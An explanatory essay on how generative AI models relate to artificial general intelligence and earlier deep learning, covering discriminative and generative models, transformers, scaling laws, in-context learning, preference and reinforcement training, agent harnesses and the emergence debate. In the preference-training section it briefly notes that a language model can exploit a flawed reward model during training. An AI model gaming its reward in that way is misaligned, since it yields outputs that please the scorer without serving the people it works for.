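# How generative AI models differ from general intelligence and from earlier deep learning

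## Deep learning, generative models and the question of how to class them

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, sound or video. The best known are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all generative models are built with deep learning, as were the programs of the 2010s that recognised photographs and played Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad ability across many kinds of cognitive task, usually at human level or above. There is no agreed test for AGI, and people dispute whether anyone has built it.

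How generative AI relates to AGI is also disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, the journalist George Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) argued that incrementally improving LLMs is not a workable route to human-level AGI, though he allowed that they could form a large part of such a system. In conversation, people often argue more bluntly that these models are a variant of deep learning and therefore not a step toward AGI.

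As far as the terms go, a model can be both deep learning and a step toward AGI, because the two terms classify models in different ways. "Deep learning" describes how engineers build a model, "general-purpose AI" how widely people can use it, and "general intelligence" what it can do and learn. Similarly, a car can be both electric and fast, since one word describes its motor and the other its performance. To conclude that a deep learning model cannot be a step toward AGI, one needs a further premise linking construction to ability, for instance that no network built this way can ever acquire something general intelligence requires. That premise may well be true, but it needs its own argument.

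### Breadth, level and the word "AGI"

The range of tasks a system can handle is separate from how well it handles them. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. A user could ask for a recipe, a translation or a poem and get a poor version of each. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel makes the same distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its degree.

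Many arguments about AGI confuse level of performance with generality. A sceptic may conclude that a chatbot is not general because it makes a silly mistake, and an enthusiast may conclude that it is because it solves a hard problem in mathematics, but both observations concern only its level at a single task. A system can be strong at one task and still be completely narrow. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) gives the example of a chess program that is no use for writing an essay on the causes of the First World War. "Human level" also varies from task to task. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, so a machine that at least matched people at every task would, as Goertzel notes, be vastly superhuman at some of them.

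The calculator also shows why breadth of use and breadth of ability need separate treatment. Accountants, nurses and engineers all use one, but they all use it for arithmetic.

The term AGI is older than any of the models now in dispute. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. He noted that such systems might copy the brain but did not have to, so the earliest known definition leaves open how they are built. Ben Goertzel learned of that paper only years later. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on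 AGI as a Field* (2013). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and a conference series began in 2006.

### What deep learning is

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit the examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Plenty of machine learning is not deep, and some AI involves hardly any learning. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on fast search and on rules its makers had written for judging positions.

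A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Many units side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Inputs and outputs are all numbers, so engineers first turn pictures into pixel values and text into numerical codes.

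A new network has random parameters and produces useless output. To train it, its builders choose a training objective, a rule that turns the network's performance on the examples into a single number called the loss. They then try to make the loss as small as possible, usually by gradient descent. A computer calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

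A model with one parameter, "output = w × input", is enough to show how gradient descent works. Here w starts at 1, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. The model outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because the slope is negative, raising w reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the error drops to 0.64. The next step brings w to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3, and the error to about 0.03. Training a real network applies the same operation to all the parameters at once, using backpropagation to find every slope in one backward sweep through the layers.

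What a neural network can do depends on its training examples, its objective, its size and how its parts connect. Researchers have used gradient descent to train both skin lesion classifiers and chatbots, so knowing that a system uses deep learning is little guide to its abilities.

### Discriminative and generative models

Statisticians also classify models by what each model estimates. A discriminative model estimates p(y given x), the probability of each label y for a given input x. A generative model estimates p(x), the distribution of inputs, or p(x, y), the joint probability of inputs and labels.

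A spam filter can be either. Suppose that 40% of incoming mail is spam, that the word "prize" occurs in 20% of spam, and that it occurs in 1% of other mail. These three numbers make up a tiny generative model. The share of all mail that is spam and contains "prize" is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the share that is legitimate and contains it is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a message with "prize" in it is spam:

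P(spam given "prize") = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.006) ≈ 0.93

A working filter does this with thousands of words. It usually assumes that the words are independent within each class. This assumption is false, but it simplifies the calculation, and it is why the method is called naive Bayes.

The discriminative counterpart is logistic regression. It gives every word a weight, adds the weights of the words present to a constant, and converts the total t into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−t). For the same mail, the constant is −0.62 and the weight of "prize" is 3.21. The total for a message with the word is 2.59, which again gives a probability of 0.93.

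The two filters give the same result for the message but contain different information. The generative model can be used to produce very crude mail by choosing "spam" with probability 0.4, then including "prize" with probability 0.2 if the message is spam and 0.01 if it is not. The discriminative model contains only −0.62 and 3.21, which are enough to classify a message but not to work out how common spam is or how often "prize" appears.

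For a long time most researchers thought it better to model no more than the task required. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice never to "solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Their results only partly support it. Given unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, and often fewer. But naive Bayes can get close to its own lowest error rate with far fewer examples. Under conditions they specify, the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of input features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. With few examples, the generative filter may therefore make fewer errors.

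Something similar is true of transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained small transformers from scratch on nine text-classification datasets, some as generative classifiers and some as discriminative ones. With twelve layers, the generative versions did better when labelled examples were scarce. With one layer, that advantage disappeared, and the discriminative version was the best choice once there was plenty of data. In this setting, "generative" describes an engineering choice with advantages and drawbacks, and is unrelated to general intelligence.

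### Next-word prediction and diffusion

A large language model is a generative model of text. The x in p(x) is now a whole passage, and there are far too many possible passages for anyone to list their probabilities. The chain rule of probability gets round this by taking the words in order:

p(dogs chase cats) = p(dogs) × p(chase given "dogs") × p(cats given "dogs chase")

This is exact, unlike the independence assumption in naive Bayes, so a network that can estimate the probability of each next word from the words so far can also estimate the probability of any passage. In practice the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words. Suppose the network gives the three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.3. The probability of the sentence is their product, 0.0003. The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, here 3.0, 3.9 and 1.2. The average is about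 2.7 nats a word, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among about 15 equally likely words. If training raises the probability of "cats" from 0.3 to 0.6, the average loss falls to about 2.5. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, uses gradient descent to reduce the loss in this way over enormous quantities of text. To generate text, the finished model produces a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

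Next-word prediction bears on breadth because labels are also words. If a model is given an email followed by "This message is", the probability it assigns to "spam" as the next word is an estimate of p(y given x), the quantity that a discriminative filter computes. A model of text in general includes an estimate like this for any task that people can write as a passage and its continuation, such as a translation, a sum or a diagnosis. Some of these estimates may be very bad, but that is a matter of the model's level of performance, not its breadth. The builders of language models solved the more general problem, which Vapnik advised against, and got a great many classifiers as a result.

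A language model is as specialised as a chess engine if judged by its pretraining objective. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google accepts this in Musser's article, but replies that the task is special because predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He also holds that AGI arrived with language. The first claim is fairly easy to accept, but the second depends on what one requires of general intelligence, so describing the pretraining objective cannot settle it.

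Most leading generators of images, audio and video use a different method, diffusion, which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes in two halves. In the forward half, which needs no learning, a program adds a little random noise to a real image, step after step, until only noise remains. In the standard version, each step shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds noise of variance β. If β is 0.02 throughout, less than 1% of the original value remains after 500 steps. In the reverse half, a network learns to remove the noise a little at a time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the many small denoising problems together teach the model to turn noise back into data. The trained model can then produce a new image from new random noise. A prompt can steer the result, and the method also works on text if the forward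 half masks out words instead of adding noise.

### The official sense of "generative AI"

Lawmakers and standards bodies use "generative" in a different sense. *Generative artificial intelligence*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers AI models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce "derived synthetic content", such as images, video, audio and text. This definition depends on what a model is for, while the statistical one depends on what it estimates. A naive Bayes spam filter is therefore generative in the statistical sense but falls outside NIST's definition, because it sorts mail rather than creating content.

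NIST also doesn't mention deep learning, but others do. Baum and Villasenor quote an IBM definition of generative AI as deep-learning models that produce high-quality content. An earlier version of a bill before the California Legislature used nearly the same wording and also defined generative AI as "deep learning models". The version that became law, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), drops the phrase and refers to an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content emulating its training data. An AI system that wrote good prose without neural networks could therefore count as generative AI under the California law but not under IBM's definition. The change makes sense for a law about labelling synthetic media, since a fake photograph misleads people in the same way whatever produced it.

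### Hard cases

The table sets several systems against both senses of "generative" and adds how wide a range of tasks each can handle.

| System | Deep learning | Generative model (statistics) | Generative AI (NIST) | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes spam filter | No | Yes | No | Narrow |
| Deep network that labels photographs | Yes | No | No | Narrow |
| Early image generator (GAN) trained on faces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
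| AlphaFold 3 | Yes | Yes, with a qualification | Arguable | Narrow |
| Language model that may answer only "spam" or "not spam" | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Narrow in use |
| Chatbot built on a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad |

A generative model need not be deep. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes naive Bayes, which is not a deep model, as an early and widely used generative approach to text.

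Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, produced many of the striking synthetic faces of the late 2010s. A draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) describes how a GAN trains a generator, which makes samples, together with a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. The discriminator is a discriminative model, so a GAN contains a discriminative model within a generative one. GANs don't fit the textbook definition of a generative model neatly, because they can produce new faces but cannot give the probability of a particular face. Statisticians still count them as generative because they represent the distribution implicitly through the samples they produce. A GAN trained on faces is deep and generative in both senses, but its ability is narrow because it only makes faces.

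AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. It uses diffusion, in which the atoms start at random positions and a network removes the noise until a structure emerges. By convention, a model like this is called generative because it samples a large object rather than outputting a label, and text-to-image models are called generative for the same reason. Under the strict definitions, however, it looks discriminative, because it estimates the probability of a structure given a list of molecules and does not model the list. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicted protein structures without diffusion. AlphaFold 3 changed the method and covers more kinds of molecules, but the task is still structure prediction. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers'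 association IEEE, lists protein structure prediction among its examples of narrow AI.

A language model that only classifies is harder to categorize, because it can be one of two quite different things. Kasa and colleagues trained some of their transformers to predict the words of a text after its label. To classify a new text, such a model tries each label and keeps the one that makes the text most probable. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) does the same with an older type of network and notes that the principle is that of naive Bayes. These models were trained on little beyond their one dataset, so the models themselves are both generative and narrow. But a company can also take a large general chatbot model and write software that lets it output only "spam" or "not spam". The product is then narrow, although the underlying model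 can still do other tasks, such as translating Portuguese. Whether this counts as generative AI under NIST's wording depends on whether one looks at the model or the product.

A model can also be general, at least to a degree, without being generative. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture, and users can make it sort photographs into almost any categories by writing new captions. It produces no pictures or text, and it is much broader than an ordinary photo classifier, though nobody would call it generally intelligent. The ISO/IEC draft allows for such models. It describes "foundation models" as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, with applications that need not involve generative AI. Gubrud's definition of AGI requires reasoning with general knowledge but does not mention making content or modelling a distribution. Every machine capable of such reasoning could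 still turn out to contain a generative model, but that would be a discovery about how intelligence works and would not follow from the meanings of "general" and "generative".

Being generative therefore doesn't imply being general, or the reverse. A GAN that draws faces and a chatbot that drafts contracts are both deep generative models, so the difference in their breadth must come from the data, the scale and the way engineers trained them.

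## What changed between earlier deep learning and today's models

In 2012, the best image-recognition network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could do nothing else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a single model, among other achievements, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, solved two problems in the physics of black holes, and produced a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

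Four examples show how earlier deep learning developed into today's models. Researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. The last column of the table covers agents such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is less certain than the others because neither company publishes full details of how it builds its models.

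| | AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo (2016) | GPT-3 (2020) | Frontier agent (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.2 million photographs with human labels | About 30 million positions from human games, then games against itself | About 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from the web | Web data, public and private datasets, output of other models |
| Objective | Predict the label | Predict experts' moves, then win; predict the winner | Predict the next token | Predict the next token, then satisfy human preferences and solve checkable problems |
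| Number of tasks | One | One | Many, some of them badly | Open-ended |
| How a new task is given | Retraining on new labelled examples | Retraining, with new rules for the search | A few examples or an instruction in the prompt | An instruction, often with files and access to software |
| Do parameters change in use? | No | No | No | Normally no |
| Tools | None | A built-in search through possible moves | None | Browser, code, files, other programs |

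### The transformer

The transformer is the network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw information from other tokens in the passage. An attention head multiplies the numbers that represent a token by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head then scores every pair of tokens by how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

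score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values.

In "Maria rang Tom because he was late", a head processing the word "he" might score "Tom" at 2, "Maria" at 1 and "rang" at 0. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (ignoring the other words), so most of what the head adds to "he" comes from "Tom". Gradient descent adjusts the three matrices, and heads that connect pronouns to names can form because they lower the loss, without anyone writing a rule about pronouns. A large model has many heads in each layer, and between the attention steps it applies ordinary layers of units to each token.

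Before 2017, neural networks for text mostly processed words one after another. A transformer processes all positions of a training passage at once, with a mask that stops each token from drawing on later ones, so a 1,000-token passage yields about 1,000 predictions in a single pass. Graphics chips are good at this kind of parallel arithmetic. However, the transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many scores.

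Attention may not be the only design that works. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions without attention. On one synthetic task, MLP-Mixer was better by an order of magnitude at learning which positions mattered. One artificial task is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that only the transformer could have made today's models possible.

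### Pretraining and scale

People had to label every photograph in AlexNet's training set. Today's language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, and the text already contains that word, so nobody has to add labels. Developers can therefore use as much text as their computers can process.

Pretraining was already common in the 2010s, when engineers often took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layers to recognise, say, skin lesions. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1 brought a similar two-step method to text, using next-word prediction instead of labels for pretraining. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning substantially beat training from scratch. But each task still needed its own fine-tuning.

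OpenAI and others then made the models larger. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a simple formula to the loss L of language models with N parameters, for cases in which neither data nor training time was the bottleneck:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls steadily but slowly as parameters are added. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times as many lowers it by about 16%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many. Formulas like this, called scaling laws, gave companies a reason to spend far more on a training run, since they could estimate beforehand how much the loss would fall.

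A model's scale includes its training data and computation as well as its parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same amount of computation, but more training text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that better data can give a smaller model the same ability as a larger one, so the model size needed for an ability is not fixed.

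### In-context learning

GPT-3 popularized a new way to give a model a task, by putting a few examples in the prompt. A user could write "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:" and the model would continue with "chien". Researchers call this few-shot prompting. It is a form of in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from the prompt with no change to its parameters. AlexNet had no comparable input, so it needed more training to do a new task.

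In 2020, GPT-3 could perform a very wide range of tasks without being retrained for any of them, but its results were uneven and mediocre overall. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64% right with an instruction alone, 68% with one example and 71% with several. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it averaged 72 with a few examples per task. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 69 after fine-tuning on each test, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89. On the SuperGLUE test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

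A network with fixed parameters can still learn from the text it is given, partly through a circuit called the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. Suppose a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again. A head in an early layer copies into each token's representation some information about the token before it, so the representation of "Okafor" records that it came after "Dr". At the second "Dr", a head in a later layer gives high weight to tokens that came after "Dr", finds "Okafor", and raises its probability as the next word. The parameters contain only the general procedure of finding what followed last time and repeating it, and the name itself comes from the text.

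Olsson's team found that these heads formed at the same point in training when models became much better at using context. For large models, that evidence was mostly correlational. Baherwani and colleagues have since tested the causal link in small ones. They used Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, and tested sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped. At the jump, some heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on either the previous token or the token to copy. The team then gave the model from just before the jump the attention patterns from just after it, changing nothing else. With the patterns replaced in 16 heads, the earlier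 model gained most of the later model's ability. This is good evidence that the earlier model had failed because it lacked these patterns, at least on simple tasks in models hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3.

Copying cannot fully explain in-context learning, because people also use it for tasks whose answers appear nowhere in the prompt. In a controlled 2022 experiment, Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford trained transformers from scratch on sequences of input-output pairs, using a new, randomly chosen linear function for each sequence. Given enough pairs from a function absent from its training data, the trained model predicted further outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for the problem.

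Attention is well suited to learning from examples in the prompt because it can do the same calculation as a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 4. Gradient descent can fit "output = w × input" to these pairs. Starting from w = 0, one step of size 0.2 on half the total squared error gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3, which predicts 12. Attention without the conversion to weights, using the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and 4 as the query, and scaled by 0.2, gives 0.2 × [(4 × 1) × 3 + (4 × 2) × 6], which is also 12. The two calculations are the same sum in a different order. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published this equivalence in 2022 and found that simple transformers trained on such problems do something very close to it.

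A fixed network can run a learning procedure on its input, and gradient descent can find that procedure without anyone programming it. It is much less clear that large language models do the same with ordinary text. Garg's models were trained only on linear functions and a few other simple families. A chatbot that translates a sentence after three examples may mostly be using them to identify a task it encountered in pretraining, rather than to learn a new one.

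### Training on instructions and preferences

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question, because a series of questions is a likely passage on the web. Instruction tuning deals with this by continuing gradient descent on examples of requests paired with good responses. The aim is for the model to respond sensibly even to kinds of requests that aren't in the examples. Wei and colleagues cite an early experiment in which instruction tuning worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a somewhat different design.

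For many requests there is no single correct response to copy, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. In preference training, the developer collects such comparisons and trains a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 0.73. A discriminative spam filter uses the same function to turn a total into a probability. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When OpenAI tried this on the GPT-3 family in 2022, people preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it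 can hardly have known more. Human comparisons are still in use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Preference training works this way, but its reward comes from a model of human preferences, which can be wrong and can be exploited by the language model as it learns. For some problems, a program can instead check the result directly, by comparing a final number with the known answer or running code against a set of tests.

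In one common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight solutions to the same problem. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, and gradient descent raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution by a corresponding amount. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so developers need problems that the model can solve some of the time. Pretraining therefore has to come first, because a network with random parameters would practically never produce a correct proof.

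The reward does not require the model to answer at once. Users had already found that language models do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Rewarding correct answers during training can lengthen and improve those steps, including attempts to check and correct earlier ones. From 2024 onwards, companies sold the resulting "reasoning models" as a separate product category. The length of the reasoning varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one abstract puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think mode used 138,000.

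Chollet and colleagues think these methods made a task reliably automatable under two conditions: the pretraining data covers the relevant knowledge, and the task offers feedback that a program can verify. Mathematics and programming meet both, which fits with how quickly models improved there. No program can verify the quality of a short story or management advice in the same way. However, their account describes the systems of 2025 and doesn't settle how far skill gained on checkable problems carries over to other work.

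### Tools, memory and agents

The model in Anthropic's system card outputs only text, but agents built on such models can operate browsers and run programs because the software around the model, called the harness, turns text into actions. The harness gives the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model then writes a request in a set format, such as a request to open a file or click the mouse. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. An agent is this loop, repeated until the task is finished or someone stops it.

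Memory can work in the same way. A model can write notes to a file and read them days later without any change to its parameters. According to Anthropic, access to such files improved Claude Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved those of the earlier Opus 4.8. It is disputed whether notes can replace continual learning, in which the parameters themselves change, and the answer matters greatly to whether these models lead to general intelligence.

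Current agents can work on a task for a long time. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

### What has not changed, and what developers disclose

Today's models still use the basic method of 2012. Developers fit the parameters of a layered network by gradient descent, and the parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Some systems, however, use test-time training, continuing gradient descent on the examples of a new task before they answer. Chollet and colleagues credit this technique with the top scores in their 2024 and 2025 competitions. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, commercial chatbots do not use it.

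That qualification is needed because developers of the leading closed models disclose little. Anthropic's system card describes the training data in general terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says that "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining. Its account of training omits the number of parameters and the network design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, about one of which covers data and training. OpenAI had already withheld the architecture of GPT-4 in 2023.

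Companies do confirm the sequence of training stages. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide some architectural details. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, is a transformer. A reasonable guess is that closed models are also transformers or close relatives, though their developers may have changed the design without disclosing it. Arguments about the newest models' limits that are based on their architecture rely on this guess.

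### A difference of kind or of degree

Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that many abilities do not improve smoothly with scale, even though the loss falls smoothly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their examples include arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and the test of word meanings that GPT-3 failed. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's design or its next-word objective might explain that failure, but the obstacle turned out to be size. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, after a version with 62 billion had failed.

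Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets all L digits right with probability p^L, while the expected number of wrong digits is L × (1 − p). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 on five-digit answers, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain. The expected number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

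The same arithmetic applies to the best-known case, three-digit addition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If each answer has three digits, the cube roots give the accuracy per digit, which is about 22%, 43% and 93%. The rise is still large but no longer abrupt. The series also has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could have seen a gradual climb in that range.

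Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

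Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but noted that this did not let anyone predict when accuracy would rise sharply. For some purposes, a score that gives no partial credit is the right one. An invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong, so steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can still mean a fairly abrupt change in what the model is useful for.

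Later work has made the simple form of both positions harder to defend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The other 28 included tasks on which performance fell with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend. One common-sense test gave a clean trend in one research project and an irregular one in another. If these results are typical, sudden jumps are only one of several ways forecasts from the loss can fail. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise treats predicting task performance as an unsolved problem, even when researchers choose their metrics carefully.

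*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines how chance in training affects sudden jumps in ability. Most scaling studies train one model of each size, but Zhao's team trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. No model succeeded below a minimum size, and above it the share of successes rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size would therefore see a sudden jump at a size determined by chance. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous score. The mirage explanation, which attributes sudden jumps to the choice of metric, would not predict this.

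They found something similar in Qwen2.5 after resetting part of the network and retraining it 80 times, although the skill there was largely answering in multiple-choice format. Baherwani's experiments are consistent with this. All ten of their models learned to continue the repeated sequence at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Some models at smaller sizes never did, and the larger models tended to learn it earlier in training.

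Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence" itself. In physics, they point out, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole can replace the description of the parts, as fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of molecules. The change need not be sudden. On this view, a jump on a benchmark is not evidence of emergence, but new organisation inside the network could be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a related criterion, that the mechanism in the large model must be qualitatively different from the one in the small model. The change from evenly spread attention to a previous-token head and a copying head seems to qualify. But it also happens in tiny models, and Krakauer and colleagues find their most persuasive example of internal reorganisation in a convolutional network, the family to which AlexNet belongs. Such changes therefore don't separate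 today's models from earlier deep learning.

Whether today's models differ from earlier deep learning in kind or in degree depends on what one compares. The loss changes by degree. Particular circuits either appear or don't, which looks like a difference in kind that occurs many times, at many model sizes. The clearest difference in kind between AlexNet and GPT-3 is that AlexNet needs new training for a new task, while GPT-3 needs only a sentence (see the table's row on new tasks). *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reaches a similar view by considering how the models are used, and locates the novelty in the range of contexts in which one system performs plausibly.

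### Two problems with "a variant of deep learning"

Earlier deep learning systems varied, and at least one, AlphaGo, resembled today's reasoning models in outline. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against itself. They trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During play, a search program used both networks to explore possible continuations. Like AlphaGo, reasoning models learn to imitate people, practise against a checker (the rules of Go, in AlphaGo's case), and spend extra computation at the time of use.

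AlphaGo used reinforcement learning and search but could only play Go, while GPT-3 used neither and could attempt almost anything that people write about. Four systems are a small sample, but they suggest that breadth comes from pretraining on varied data, together with in-context learning. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have improved performance, though training on many different kinds of problems may also widen the range of tasks a model can do.

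The term "generative model" may describe only part of a 2026 agent. After pretraining, a language model is generative in the statistical sense because it estimates the distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning then moves it away from that distribution and towards outputs that earn rewards. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before a proof no longer estimates what people write. It still produces text, so it remains generative AI in the everyday sense, but "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions, describes it at least as well.

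The model also runs within a harness, which includes files, a browser and other programs, most of which involve no deep learning. These parts can greatly affect performance. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on one set of puzzles from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost per task. An argument about what a fixed network can do by itself may therefore not apply to the agent. For example, a network that performs a limited amount of arithmetic per token cannot multiply arbitrarily long numbers in a single step, but it can call a calculator.

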